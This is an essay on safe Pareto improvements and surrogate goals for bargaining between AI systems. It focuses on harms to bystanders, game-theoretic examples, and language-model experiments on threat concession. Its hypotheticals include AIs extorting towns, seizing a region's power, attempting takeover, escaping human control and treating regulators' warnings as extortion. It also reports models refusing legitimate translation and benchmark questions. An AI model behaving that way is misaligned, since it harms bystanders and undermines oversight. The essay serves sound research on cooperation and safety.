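In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story of the desert with oil under it, Aliceland and Bobbesia each appoint a commission to decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can send an army or only the country's leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Demand Game and give it these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

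| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bobbesia does, Aliceland gets more from either option with an army than from either option without one. Against an armed demand, for example, it gets −3 or 0 with an army and −5 without. In game theory terms, the armed options strictly dominate the unarmed ones, so by default the commissions always choose an armed option and decide only whether to demand or refrain. If both demand, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

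Now suppose the two parliaments change their instructions. The commissions may send only leaders, and they must treat a clash between the leaders as if it gave each country −3, although it really gives each of them 1. The commissions then face exactly the same numbers as in the armed part of the original game. A commission that would have demanded with an army should now demand with its leader, and one that would have refrained should still refrain. The real payoffs compare as follows:

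| What the commissions choose | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both gain 4 in the first, so the parliaments don't need to know which row they are in. If each commission demanded with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain would be larger if the commissions were more aggressive.

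A country that sends only its leader against an army gets −5, so each parliament has to make its instruction depend on the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an instruction that works like a computer program: play the leaders-only game if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise demand with an army. Neither parliament then gains by switching to a different instruction. They prove that players can support any SPI in this way, as long as the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

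### What the definition covers

Let G be the original game, G′ the game that the new instructions create, and Π(G) the outcome that the representatives reach when they play G. Let u_i(x) be the value of outcome x to player i by that player's original standards. Then G′ is an SPI on G if, with certainty,

u_i(Π(G′)) ≥ u_i(Π(G)) for every player i.

It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has a positive chance of doing better.

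The argument for the Demand Game relies on two assumptions about Π, one of which is that representatives never play strictly dominated options and that removing those options doesn't change how they play. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own, delegate further or play repeatedly. AIs that deploy subagents with fixed instructions may do all three.

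Surrogate goals also need the other assumption, that representatives play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. A possible objection is that Schelling points stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. But armies and leaders differ in context, as do blackouts and burning banknotes.

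Even if both assumptions hold, i stands only for players, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call the leaders' clash harmless only "for the original players". Sauerberg and Oesterheld later generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes and measured SPIs partly by how much they raised "social welfare", which in this literature means the sum of the players' payoffs. That sum leaves out bystanders, so an SPI could score well even if it ruined a region.

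One of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes involves an outsider. In a version of Chicken, the players sell a security that pays its holder 24 if both dare and nothing otherwise. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the security has an expected value of 24 × (1/6)² = 2/3, and a buyer who pays that much loses the money 35 times out of 36. Sauerberg and Oesterheld say the scheme is an ordinary bet for the buyer, not a safe Pareto improvement. They find this unproblematic because outside parties have no inherent stake in the outcome and no control over it. A bystander has no control either, but does have a stake and can't decline to take part.

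### A cheaper war that costs the region more

Suppose two AIs dispute control of some satellites, and each can insist or yield. If both insist, they wreck each other's hardware in orbit, and each AI gets a payoff of −10. People on the ground lose some navigation services, which gives bystanders a payoff of −5 on a separate scale.

The AIs then agree to simulate the fight and accept the result. Their hardware survives, so each gets −2. But both must trust the simulation, so it has to be very detailed, and they take over a region's power supply to run it. Bystanders now get −50, not counting any suffering among simulated participants.

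| What the AIs do | AIs, real fight | AIs, simulated fight | Bystanders, real fight | Bystanders, simulated fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −10, −10 | −2, −2 | −5 | −50 |
| Only the first insists | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second insists | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

As in the Demand Game, the AIs agree to bargain as if a simulated fight gave each of them −10, so they insist and yield exactly as before. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If the probability that both insist is p, then on average each AI gains 8p and bystanders lose 45p. At p = 0.1, each AI gains 0.8 and bystanders lose 4.5.

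Bystanders in the region are no better off at any value of p, because the simulated fight takes place in exactly the cases where the real one would have. The same reasoning shows that the AIs are no worse off.

### When the guarantee reaches bystanders

The swap would not have been an SPI if one of the AIs had minded the blackout enough. Let w(x) be the bystanders' welfare in outcome x, and suppose an SPI replaces outcome x with x′. Bystanders are safe if there is a player i for whom, in every such swap,

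u_i(x′) ≥ u_i(x) only if w(x′) ≥ w(x).

To guarantee that an SPI doesn't hurt bystanders, at least one player's payoff has to rise and fall with their welfare across the outcomes being swapped. An SPI has to leave every player at least as well off, so any swap that hurt the bystanders would also hurt that player and would not qualify.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can protect bystanders even if the players don't care about them. In the Demand Game, the only change that matters is that a clash between leaders replaces a war. Both countries prefer the clash for their own reasons, and the SPI spares the people in the desert a war even though neither parliament considered them.

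An AI that cares about bystanders may still not care enough to reject a simulated fight. Suppose one of the AIs in the satellite dispute adds λ times the bystanders' welfare to its own payoff. Simulating the fight then changes its payoff by 8 − 45λ, so it rejects the simulation only if λ is above 8/45, or about 0.18. An AI with a λ of 0.1 has real concern for the region but still gains 3.5 by cutting off the region's power. If the AI rejects the simulation, the AIs fight for real and bystanders still get −5.

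Swaps can also change outcomes in which nobody was going to fight. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with a navy or just an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is dominated, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, their payoffs are 5 and 0 respectively.

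In the SPI, the countries first write their choices on paper, and a prior agreement turns those choices into real actions. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", a lottery gives control of the whole seaway to the first country two times out of three and to the second otherwise. On average they get 5 and 2, so neither is worse off. But a shipping company from a third country may now face a single power that controls the whole route and can charge what it likes, even though the default in this case was also peaceful. If both countries write "navy", they still go to war five times out of eight.

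### Dropping the doomsday device

DiGiovanni treats simulated conflict as one form of renegotiation. An AI with a renegotiation program first bargains as it would without one. If bargaining fails and the other AI also has such a program, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they switch to that outcome if their proposals match.

A proposal can replace fighting with a lottery rather than a simulation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) mention two parties who would go to war over a territory but instead accept a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won. The AIs might find this about as good as a simulated fight, but it would be far better for the region because a lottery uses hardly any electricity.

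In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor, an artificial superintelligence. A demands a 50% share of those values no matter what. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, both AIs make the same demands, but when the talks fail, both propose to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

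This is better for both AIs, but the gain for humans depends on details that the example leaves open. If the device would kill everyone, and humans have a chance q of surviving the struggle between the AIs with some control over their future, then they gain q. That chance could be considerable if the AIs weaken each other, or close to zero if either winner would get rid of humans anyway. If the device would only wreck the AIs' own infrastructure, humans might be better off if B used it. The effect on animals and digital minds would depend largely on what kind of world the winner built.

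Humans also have no share in what the AIs are dividing. Even if B had accepted A's demand and the two had split the successor's values equally, humans would have received only what A and B wanted for them.

### Whether AIs would choose an SPI

An SPI makes every player better off if all of them adopt it, but each might still refuse for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this in games between programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives the two principals 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, the third gives them 1 each, and no meeting gives them nothing. If each assistant is confident that the other will yield, each insists on its favourite slot and there is no meeting.

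DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each does at least as well in expectation by using a renegotiation program as by not using one. But the players could still disagree about which improvement to settle on. So in a second version, each program outputs a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

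Under a further assumption of the same kind, players are always willing to accept improvements at least up to the point where each gets its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the scheduling example, each principal is then guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

These results assume independent commitments and programs that can read each other exactly. DiGiovanni writes in a later agenda that the second algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

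Like everything else in the theory, "efficient" is defined only in terms of the players' outcomes. Two AIs meeting these conditions in the satellite dispute could both be willing to accept the simulated fight, for the same reasons that the assistants accept a second-best slot. If AIs are likely to adopt SPIs on their own, bystanders have more reason to worry about which ones they adopt.

Oesterheld has pointed out a separate gap in the justification for SPIs. The proof for the Demand Game shows that the leaders-only game is better than the default, but not better than every other instruction the parliaments could give. For example, Aliceland might prefer to tell its commission that a clash between leaders is worth −1 instead of −3, so that the commission demands more often. DiGiovanni suggests that one way to close the gap is to look for changes that improve on any strategies the players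 might have started with, not just one default, which DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do.

### Letting an outsider choose the game

Bystanders would be in a much stronger position if someone who cared about them could choose which game the AIs play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies this kind of chooser. In its first example, someone must pick one of two games for Alice and Bob to play tomorrow and has a stake in the result, perhaps as a friend of one of them.

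The chooser cannot predict how Alice and Bob will play either game, but may know how the two games are related. For instance, if the games have the same structure, mutual daring in one means mutual daring in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer represent each game as a variable whose value is its outcome, and each known relation between two games as a constraint on their variables. They call the variables and constraints together a binary constraint structure. One game is a safe improvement on another if the chooser likes its outcome at least as much as the other's in every combination of outcomes that the constraints allow.

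The chooser can judge outcomes by its own preferences, which may be unrelated to what the agents want and may not rank every pair of outcomes. For example, a group of choosers could treat one outcome as better than another only when all its members agree.

In the satellite dispute, a chooser who cares only about bystanders should forbid the simulation. Bystanders get −5 from the real fight and −50 from the simulated one, and nothing else differs, so by this standard the original game is a safe improvement on the one with the simulation. The chooser doesn't need to estimate how often the AIs would clash to conclude this.

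A chooser who wants to leave neither the AIs nor the bystanders worse off cannot rank the two games, because each is worse than the other for someone. But a lottery that gave each AI −2 and bystanders 0 would be a safe improvement on both games by this stricter standard.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changes that make one option more attractive. Suppose two AIs get 8 each if both disarm and 7 each if both stay armed. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. If a government pays 1 to each AI that disarms, it seems reasonable to assume that an AI that would have disarmed anyway still will, and that one that would have stayed armed may or may not switch. If each AI that disarms makes the town safer, the payment is a safe improvement for the town.

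With arbitrary constraints, finding safe improvements is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. But for assumptions like the ones used here, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a chooser can find every safe improvement in a given set of games in a manageable amount of time by repeatedly combining the constraints.

### Could humanity be the chooser?

Humanity, or someone acting for it, would first need control over which games are available. Developers and governments have some of this control as long as they decide what AIs are allowed to operate and how much electricity they get. For example, a grid operator can rule out a simulated war by refusing to power it. Once AIs escape human control, they will choose the games themselves.

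Whoever sets the rules also has to stay out of the conflict. If a government would change the rules to save a town, an AI can threaten the town to get the rules it wants, which makes the government another target for threats. Setting the rules before any dispute begins and making them hard to change would help.

The chooser also has to know how the AIs value the outcomes to tell whether two games have the same structure. If an AI is misaligned, its developers may be wrong about how it values them. In the satellite dispute, the chooser's conclusion also depends on the AIs keeping their promise to bargain as if a simulated fight were real.

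Disagreement among people may matter less than expected, because the theory allows for preferences that leave many questions open. For example, nearly everyone would agree that a region is better off with electricity than without it. Rivalry between governments is more of a problem, because if each sets rules to benefit its own AIs, the governments are playing a game themselves, and people in other countries are its bystanders. Animals and digital minds would depend on somebody else's preferences in any case.

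A single government or large developer could therefore make some early decisions, such as what AIs may use as weapons or collateral. It is much harder to imagine humanity as a whole making decisions during a war between AIs.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Rules and agreements also need enforcement, which is difficult for surrogate goals because they are hard to verify. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead study promises that anyone can check afterwards from the players' actions. Players might promise not to use certain actions, or to let choices made on paper decide what they do, as in the seaway dispute. If they can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, they can also promise to act on that information in an agreed way. Courts or damage to a player's reputation could enforce such promises.

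Bystanders can also check whether two AIs have kept a promise, such as one never to attack power grids. But they would discover a violation only after losing power, and an AI that expects to win outright has little reason to fear for its reputation or obey a judge.

Banning a harmful action can also change how the AIs use their remaining actions, so a ban doesn't necessarily benefit even the AIs themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any set of bans that amounts to an SPI is NP-complete, which makes the problem impractical to solve for some large games.

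Courts have an advantage over reputation here because they can consider people who never signed the agreement. An AI builds its reputation mainly with the parties it bargains with, who may not care what happens to a distant region. A court could refuse to enforce the satellite agreement unless the AIs found another source of power for their simulation.

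## Concessions, bolder demands and their cost to bystanders

A surrogate goal can work as intended and still leave bystanders worse off than they need to be, because the target AI gives in as often as before and may give away things people depend on. The AI may also neglect people while it guards a stand-in target that doesn't matter. Once both sides know that conflict has become less destructive, they may bargain more aggressively.

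### What the threatener still gets

Suppose the data centre in the worked example also holds a hospital network's patient records. Losing them does patients harm of 600, on the scale on which a blackout does the town harm of 1,000. The target AI concedes with probability 0.7, so without a surrogate goal each threat does expected harm of

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 600 = 300 + 420 = 720.

A surrogate goal that works perfectly removes the 300 and leaves the 420.

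Bystanders as a group still gain if the number of threats stays the same, but it may rise. Some developers might train their AI never to endanger people, which would stop it from threatening the town but not from threatening to burn its own money. If such AIs raise the number of threats by more than about 71%, the extra concessions do more harm than the blackouts did. If each concession did harm of only 100, threats would have to become more than five times as common for that to happen. The patients lose from any increase in threats, because the town gets the benefit of the surrogate goal.

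The threatener may also demand that the target AI help it harm people, for example by giving it the addresses of dissidents or by no longer defending another city's water supply against intruders. An AI without a surrogate goal that agreed would at least be protecting the town, whereas an AI with one would be giving up the dissidents to save some banknotes. But if the AI predictably let the banknotes burn, the threatener would go back to threatening the town.

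Developers could rule out some concessions altogether, such as helping to harm people. DiGiovanni's definition of concession equivalence compares responses to the same demand, so an AI that always refuses such demands can satisfy it, as long as it refuses just as firmly when the threat is against the town as when it is against the stand-in. But if developers add this rule only because they expect refusals to be harmless now, any threatener that ignores the stand-in will cause more blackouts.

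### Guarding the stand-in

An AI that minds a fire as much as a blackout has a reason to prevent fires even when nobody is making threats. It would value a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of either event equally, so it might spend half of its safety budget protecting banknotes from fire. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn money to protest against capitalism. An agent that feared water guns as much as real ones might similarly lobby for a ban on water guns.

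The same aversion could distort much larger decisions. Suppose an AI can choose between an excellent future for humanity with a small risk that somebody creates the stand-in, and a mediocre future without that risk. If it considers the stand-in worse than any other outcome, it may choose the mediocre future. This is more likely if the stand-in is easy to create. If it were a certain arrangement of boxes on a table, for example, somebody would eventually create it out of curiosity.

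Baumann's platinum sphere avoids most of this because it is so rare. Burned money is a worse choice because banknotes burn in house fires and central banks routinely destroy worn ones. It would still deter pranksters, who would have to burn $900,000 to upset the AI as much as a blackout would.

Baumann considers a dormant surrogate goal more elegant, because the AI would have no reason to worry about house fires or art. But the AI would have to recognise threats, and the line between threats and other behaviour is blurry. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than they would be by default. One possible default is what the other party would do if it cared only about its own interests. By that standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion.

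If the principals agreed to swap destructive actions for harmless ones, they would avoid the guarding problem, since neither AI would have a stand-in to protect. But this requires the threatener's principal to cooperate, while a target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own.

### Bandits without weapons

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's case for SPIs assumes that the players bargain as they would have without the SPI. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík objects that the players, or the people who choose them, know that SPIs exist. A company might deliberately make its AI more aggressive because fights now harm it less. It might also come to favour aggressive models without noticing why. Tougher AIs will spread even without anyone changing their mind if AIs vary at random and the tougher ones earn more.

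Kovařík illustrates this with a caravan that carries goods worth 10 through bandit country. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the rest. After each side spends 1 on food, both are left with 3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures both sides, and each gets −2. By default, the caravan gives in.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they had weapons. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits go home hungry with −1. Before the caravan leaves, the merchant who owns it decides whether it will give in or resist, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI:

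| Merchant's instruction ↓ / Bandit leader's choice → | No SPI | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandit leader does better with the SPI whatever the merchant chooses, getting 4 instead of 3 if the caravan doesn't resist and −1 instead of −2 if it does. Knowing this, the merchant tells the caravan to resist and gets 9 instead of 4. So the only equilibrium is for the caravan to resist and the bandits to use the SPI. The bandits end up with −1, down from 3, although an SPI is supposed to leave nobody worse off.

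The caravan's passengers are bystanders, and this equilibrium is good for them because nobody brings a weapon. But the bandits may anticipate this. If the merchant can observe the bandit leader's choice before giving instructions, the leader should keep the weapons, because the caravan then gives in and the bandits get 3, whereas going unarmed would get them −1. The passengers are then no better off than they were at the start. The outcome is worse if each side thinks it is committing first. The merchant then commits to resisting, the bandits commit to bringing weapons, and the passengers get caught in a fight that wouldn't have happened by default.

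A few bandit groups that keep their weapons are enough to put passengers at risk. Suppose many merchants and bandit groups meet at random, and a share ε of the groups is still armed. A caravan that always resists gets 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average, and one that always gives in gets 4(1 − ε) + 3ε, so resisting pays better whenever ε is below one half. If a tenth of the groups are armed, resisting earns 7.9 instead of 3.9, so resistance spreads and one ambush in ten turns into a fight, whereas none did before the SPI. Armed groups do badly against these caravans and should eventually die out or switch, but passengers get hurt in the meantime, and some groups may never learn.

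### When the rangers leave

Kovařík also lets the players opt out. The bandits can take up farming, and they do because it gives them a payoff of 1 rather than −1. The caravan then travels without being attacked, which is good for the merchant and the passengers.

But the group that takes a share of the goods might be useful. Suppose it consists of rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters, so that a caravan travelling without them gets −1. The merchant can also stay at home and get 0:

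| Merchant ↓ / Rangers → | No SPI | SPI | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Stay home | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

Without the SPI, the merchant could keep paying the rangers their share, and each side would get a payoff of 3. With the SPI, the rangers expect the caravan to resist, so they leave, and the merchant stays at home because the forest is now dangerous. Their payoffs fall to 1 and 0. Anyone who lives in the forest also loses the rangers, despite having had no say.

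Police and tax offices also rely on threats, and Kovařík asks whether SPIs could deal with harmful threats without disrupting useful ones. If a harmless substitute replaced a regulator's threat to shut down a dangerous AI, its developer might take more risks with other people's safety.

Bystanders can even benefit from conflict. In a price war, for example, two companies lose money while their customers pay less. If the companies' AIs bargained as if a price war would follow but then skipped it, both companies would gain and their customers would pay more. This would break antitrust law in most countries. Kovařík therefore warns that SPIs might empower bad actors, though this worry applies to research on cooperation between AIs in general.

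### Lawyers and other replies

Oesterheld replied that he and his colleagues were well aware that players must keep their other behaviour unchanged. He agrees that this requirement matters but finds it less unrealistic than Kovařík does. For example, if an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide all its later decisions, including how tough to be. The problem is also smaller when an SPI covers one isolated dispute and a representative makes all the decisions.

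Oesterheld imagines two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them. Each signs a contract to pay their lawyer only in proportion to the payoffs in the SPI's version of the game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about water guns. A client can beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea.

A client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the SPI. Oesterheld doubts that people can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, and notes that they may just use their usual lawyer. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. AI developers are probably even better at picking an aggressive model, since they can test it in thousands of negotiations before releasing it. To reassure threateners, a developer could deploy the same model it would have used without the SPI, but it would have to prove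 that it had done so.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the caravan's commitment should also cover the way it decides how tough to be. The caravan would work out the best policy for a world in which all bandits carry weapons, then stick to that policy when bandits come unarmed. Bandits should put down their weapons only for a caravan that has made this stronger commitment. Kovařík accepts that this would solve the problem but does not know how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world without the SPI might have developed so differently that nobody can say what the caravan would have done there.

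Repeated dealings may help. If the same merchants and bandits meet indefinitely, they can settle into an equilibrium in which the caravans give in and the bandits stay unarmed. The merchants keep giving in because they expect the bandits to bring back their weapons if the caravans start resisting. Passengers are safe as long as the merchants believe this.

### Keeping demands unchanged

DiGiovanni treats the problem as moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An SPI may preserve the demands an agent had when adopting it, but an agent that expected the SPI to soften any conflict may already have chosen higher demands. Counterparts who foresee this will take part only if their participation doesn't encourage such demands. They might insist on participation independence, where the agent bargains as if they hadn't taken part, or on foreknowledge independence, where it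 bargains as if it had known in advance that they wouldn't. DiGiovanni's working definitions of both conditions also require the SPI itself to leave the agent's demands unchanged.

In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart participates, which satisfies participation independence. But the agent would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't participate, so it violates foreknowledge independence. When agents choose their strategies independently, neither can respond to the other's choice, so participation independence holds automatically. A developer who builds a bolder AI because they expect everyone to use SPIs would therefore still satisfy participation independence.

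The case for participation independence is simple, since it means a counterpart that agrees to the SPI is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that an AI satisfying it won't become more aggressive towards counterparts that never use SPIs.

This advantage is crucial for bystanders. Suppose an AI bargains with 100 counterparts, each of which demands 50%. If talks fail, eighty of them use SPIs and burn money, while the other twenty each cut off a different town's power. If the AI demands 50%, the demands are compatible and nobody fights. If it demands 60%, all 100 negotiations fail and twenty towns lose power. The AI satisfies participation independence in both cases. Under foreknowledge independence, it would have demanded only 50%, assuming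 it would have demanded that from a counterpart it knew would fight for real.

The agents may have little reason to insist on foreknowledge independence. A counterpart that uses the SPI cares about its own bargaining position, which participation independence may protect well enough, and it has nothing at stake in disputes with the other twenty. The towns would need a developer or regulator to impose the stricter condition for them. That developer or regulator would face the difficulty Kovařík raises, which is establishing what an AI would have demanded under different expectations. Foreknowledge independence also doesn't help the patients who lose their records, since it only keeps concessions at their old level.

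### Refusing every threat

A target AI that never gave in would make no concessions, and might not need a surrogate goal if threateners believed it. Whether this helps hostages depends on how many threats it deters. Take a hundred threats of the kind that the hospital and the town faced, and suppose that threateners carry out every threat the AI refuses:

| Policy | Threats made | Blackouts | Harm from blackouts | Harm from concessions | Total harm |
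|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 30 | 30,000 | 42,000 | 72,000 |
| Working surrogate goal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Never concede, 90% deterred | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Never concede, 50% deterred | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Never concede, none deterred | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

If never conceding deters more than 58 of the hundred threats, it does less total harm than a working surrogate goal. But the two policies harm different people. Patients always prefer an AI that never concedes. The townspeople prefer the surrogate goal unless never conceding deters every threat. Compared with no defence, never conceding leaves them better off only if it deters more than 70 threats.

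It is hard to predict how many threats refusal would deter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages others to make threats, so the target may lose much more by conceding than the threatener demanded. A firm refusal should therefore discourage future threateners too. But a threatener can commit to its threat before the target commits to refusing, and the essay finds no obvious winner even when each agent can read the other's source code.

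If only one side can predict the other, the side being predicted may have the advantage, because it can commit and its opponent will see the commitment and have to adapt. This suggests that an AI with transparent goals could deter threateners that study it carefully, but it would not deter one that never examined it.

The record of governments refusing concessions to kidnappers is discouraging for hostages. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, published by the think tank New America, found that Americans made up about a fifth of Western hostages taken since 2001, but 41 of the 90 murdered by their kidnappers. New America partly blames the strict American policy against concessions and finds no clear evidence that it makes kidnappers less likely to target Americans. However, other research on political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 found that citizens of countries known for making concessions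 were more likely to become hostages. The United States is also an unusually prominent target, which makes it difficult to compare with other countries. An AI might be able to prove that it will refuse concessions, whereas kidnappers could rarely be certain that a government would keep its word.

An AI that refuses all threats also has to decide what counts as one. If it treats a court order or a safety inspector's warning as extortion, it may ignore the institutions that protect bystanders from it.

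When both sides have some claim, an AI could compromise by accepting bold demands only some of the time. Yudkowsky describes such a rule for two players splitting twelve chips, where an even split would be fair. If one player demands seven, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the first can expect slightly less than six chips. By the same logic, an AI could accept a demand for 60% of a resource slightly less than five times in six. The other side would gain nothing by making bold demands, and only about one in six would end in a clash.

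The rule protects less well against extortion. A threatener that demands somebody else's data centre has no fair share of it, so the acceptable probability of giving in falls to zero. The AI then never concedes, and the town's safety depends entirely on whether threateners believe that it never will.

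## What experiments with language models show

The target AI in the worked example concedes to 70% of threats, whether the threatener would cut the power or burn its own money. Oesterheld and colleagues tested how closely language models can match this consistency. With the right method, their models treated the two kinds of threat very similarly. But they did not include a threatener that could choose what to threaten, or measure what happened to bystanders.

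### The scenarios

The researchers had GPT-4 draft 101 short scenarios and then had to correct most of them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an overpriced listing in its directory. Each scenario comes with three threats. In the original threat, ScamCo will spend a stated sum on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of money. In the pointless threat, the threatener will waste the money on something nobody cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. The pointless threat is there to identify models that concede to anything phrased as a threat.

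That check was necessary because, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that people in the training data rarely make pointless threats, so a model that reads a threat to bake very salty bread may assume that the target has a reason to mind. Other models seemed never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because the model already treats all threats alike. The final prompt therefore told models to ignore threats that would not hurt the user and to concede to highly effective ones.

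The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. Let p_s be the rate at which the unmodified model concedes to the original threat in scenario s, and q_s the rate at which the modified model concedes to the surrogate threat. The main measure of error is the average of

(q_s − p_s)²

over all scenarios. With only 20 answers, chance alone makes this look too large. Two identical models that each concede 70% of the time would typically appear to differ by about 14 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the estimated sampling noise, so some of their estimates are slightly negative when the true gap is close to zero.

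### Four ways to build in the goal

The simplest method is a long prompt that explains surrogate goals, gives labelled examples, and tells the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 like one spending $1,000 to harm the user.

The second method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In two of the main versions, they paired each surrogate threat with answers that a model had given to the original threat. The model learned to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning about, for example, rumours, which the researchers admit is somewhat unnatural. It also had to learn how often to give in, so if the unmodified model gave in two times out of ten, the training examples had to keep roughly that ratio. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from those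 of the more capable GPT-4.

The third method uses three separate requests to a model:

1. **Detection:** The model checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own banknotes.
2. **Translation:** If so, it rewrites the text so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more natural threat. In one example, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher spends more on promotion. In the rewritten version, the author threatens to leave the publisher.
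3. **Response:** The model answers the rewritten text in a fresh context, using the ordinary prompt.

The fresh context keeps the model from seeing that the threat was originally about burning money, so it can't refuse more often because it judges the fire harmless. It also has no extra instructions to distract it. If the translation is accurate, the model should concede as often as it would to an ordinary threat, because it is the same unmodified model answering the same kind of question. The researchers did not test whether one model could do as well working through all three steps in a single context.

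The fourth method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

The three-step method applies concession equivalence as a rule, so no part of the system needs an aversion to money being burned. A threatener that could inspect the software might find three short prompts easier to check than a value trained into a model. It would still have to check that the developer hadn't added a fourth step that overrules the answer.

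### Results

Fine-tuning matched the original concession rates best, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested. An error of 0.001 on the researchers' measure corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

| Method | Match between surrogate and original threats | Change in behaviour when money may burn but nobody makes a threat |
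|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios. In 266, somebody plans to burn money, often as performance art, and in the other 950 money may burn by accident. The model can either act to save the money or do something else. Some scenarios use the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash. A model with a narrow surrogate goal should behave as it did before it was given the goal, and the three-step method came closest to this. For bystanders, these scenarios test whether the AI will neglect them to protect money.

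Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to original threats almost unchanged, while the single prompt altered them. This matters for human bystanders because someone who has never heard of surrogate goals may still take a person hostage.

To check for broader damage, the researchers also gave the models general-knowledge, mathematics and programming problems. They found little or no loss from fine-tuning or the three-step method. GPT-4 did not do much worse with the single prompt, but Claude 3 Opus did, apparently mostly because it refused more questions. The single prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness.

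The models were also asked whether they agreed with statements typical of various personas, such as psychopaths or people who want powerful positions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method changed few or no answers. But the models refused to answer so often that only 197 of about 2,200 statements were usable, so the result is weak evidence against the worry that training an odd aversion into a model could distort its character.

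On balance, the researchers favour the three-step method. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Such refusals could be a serious problem for hostages, because the translator has to write out the threat that the fire replaces, and a model trained to be harmless may be especially reluctant to write a threat to black out a town.

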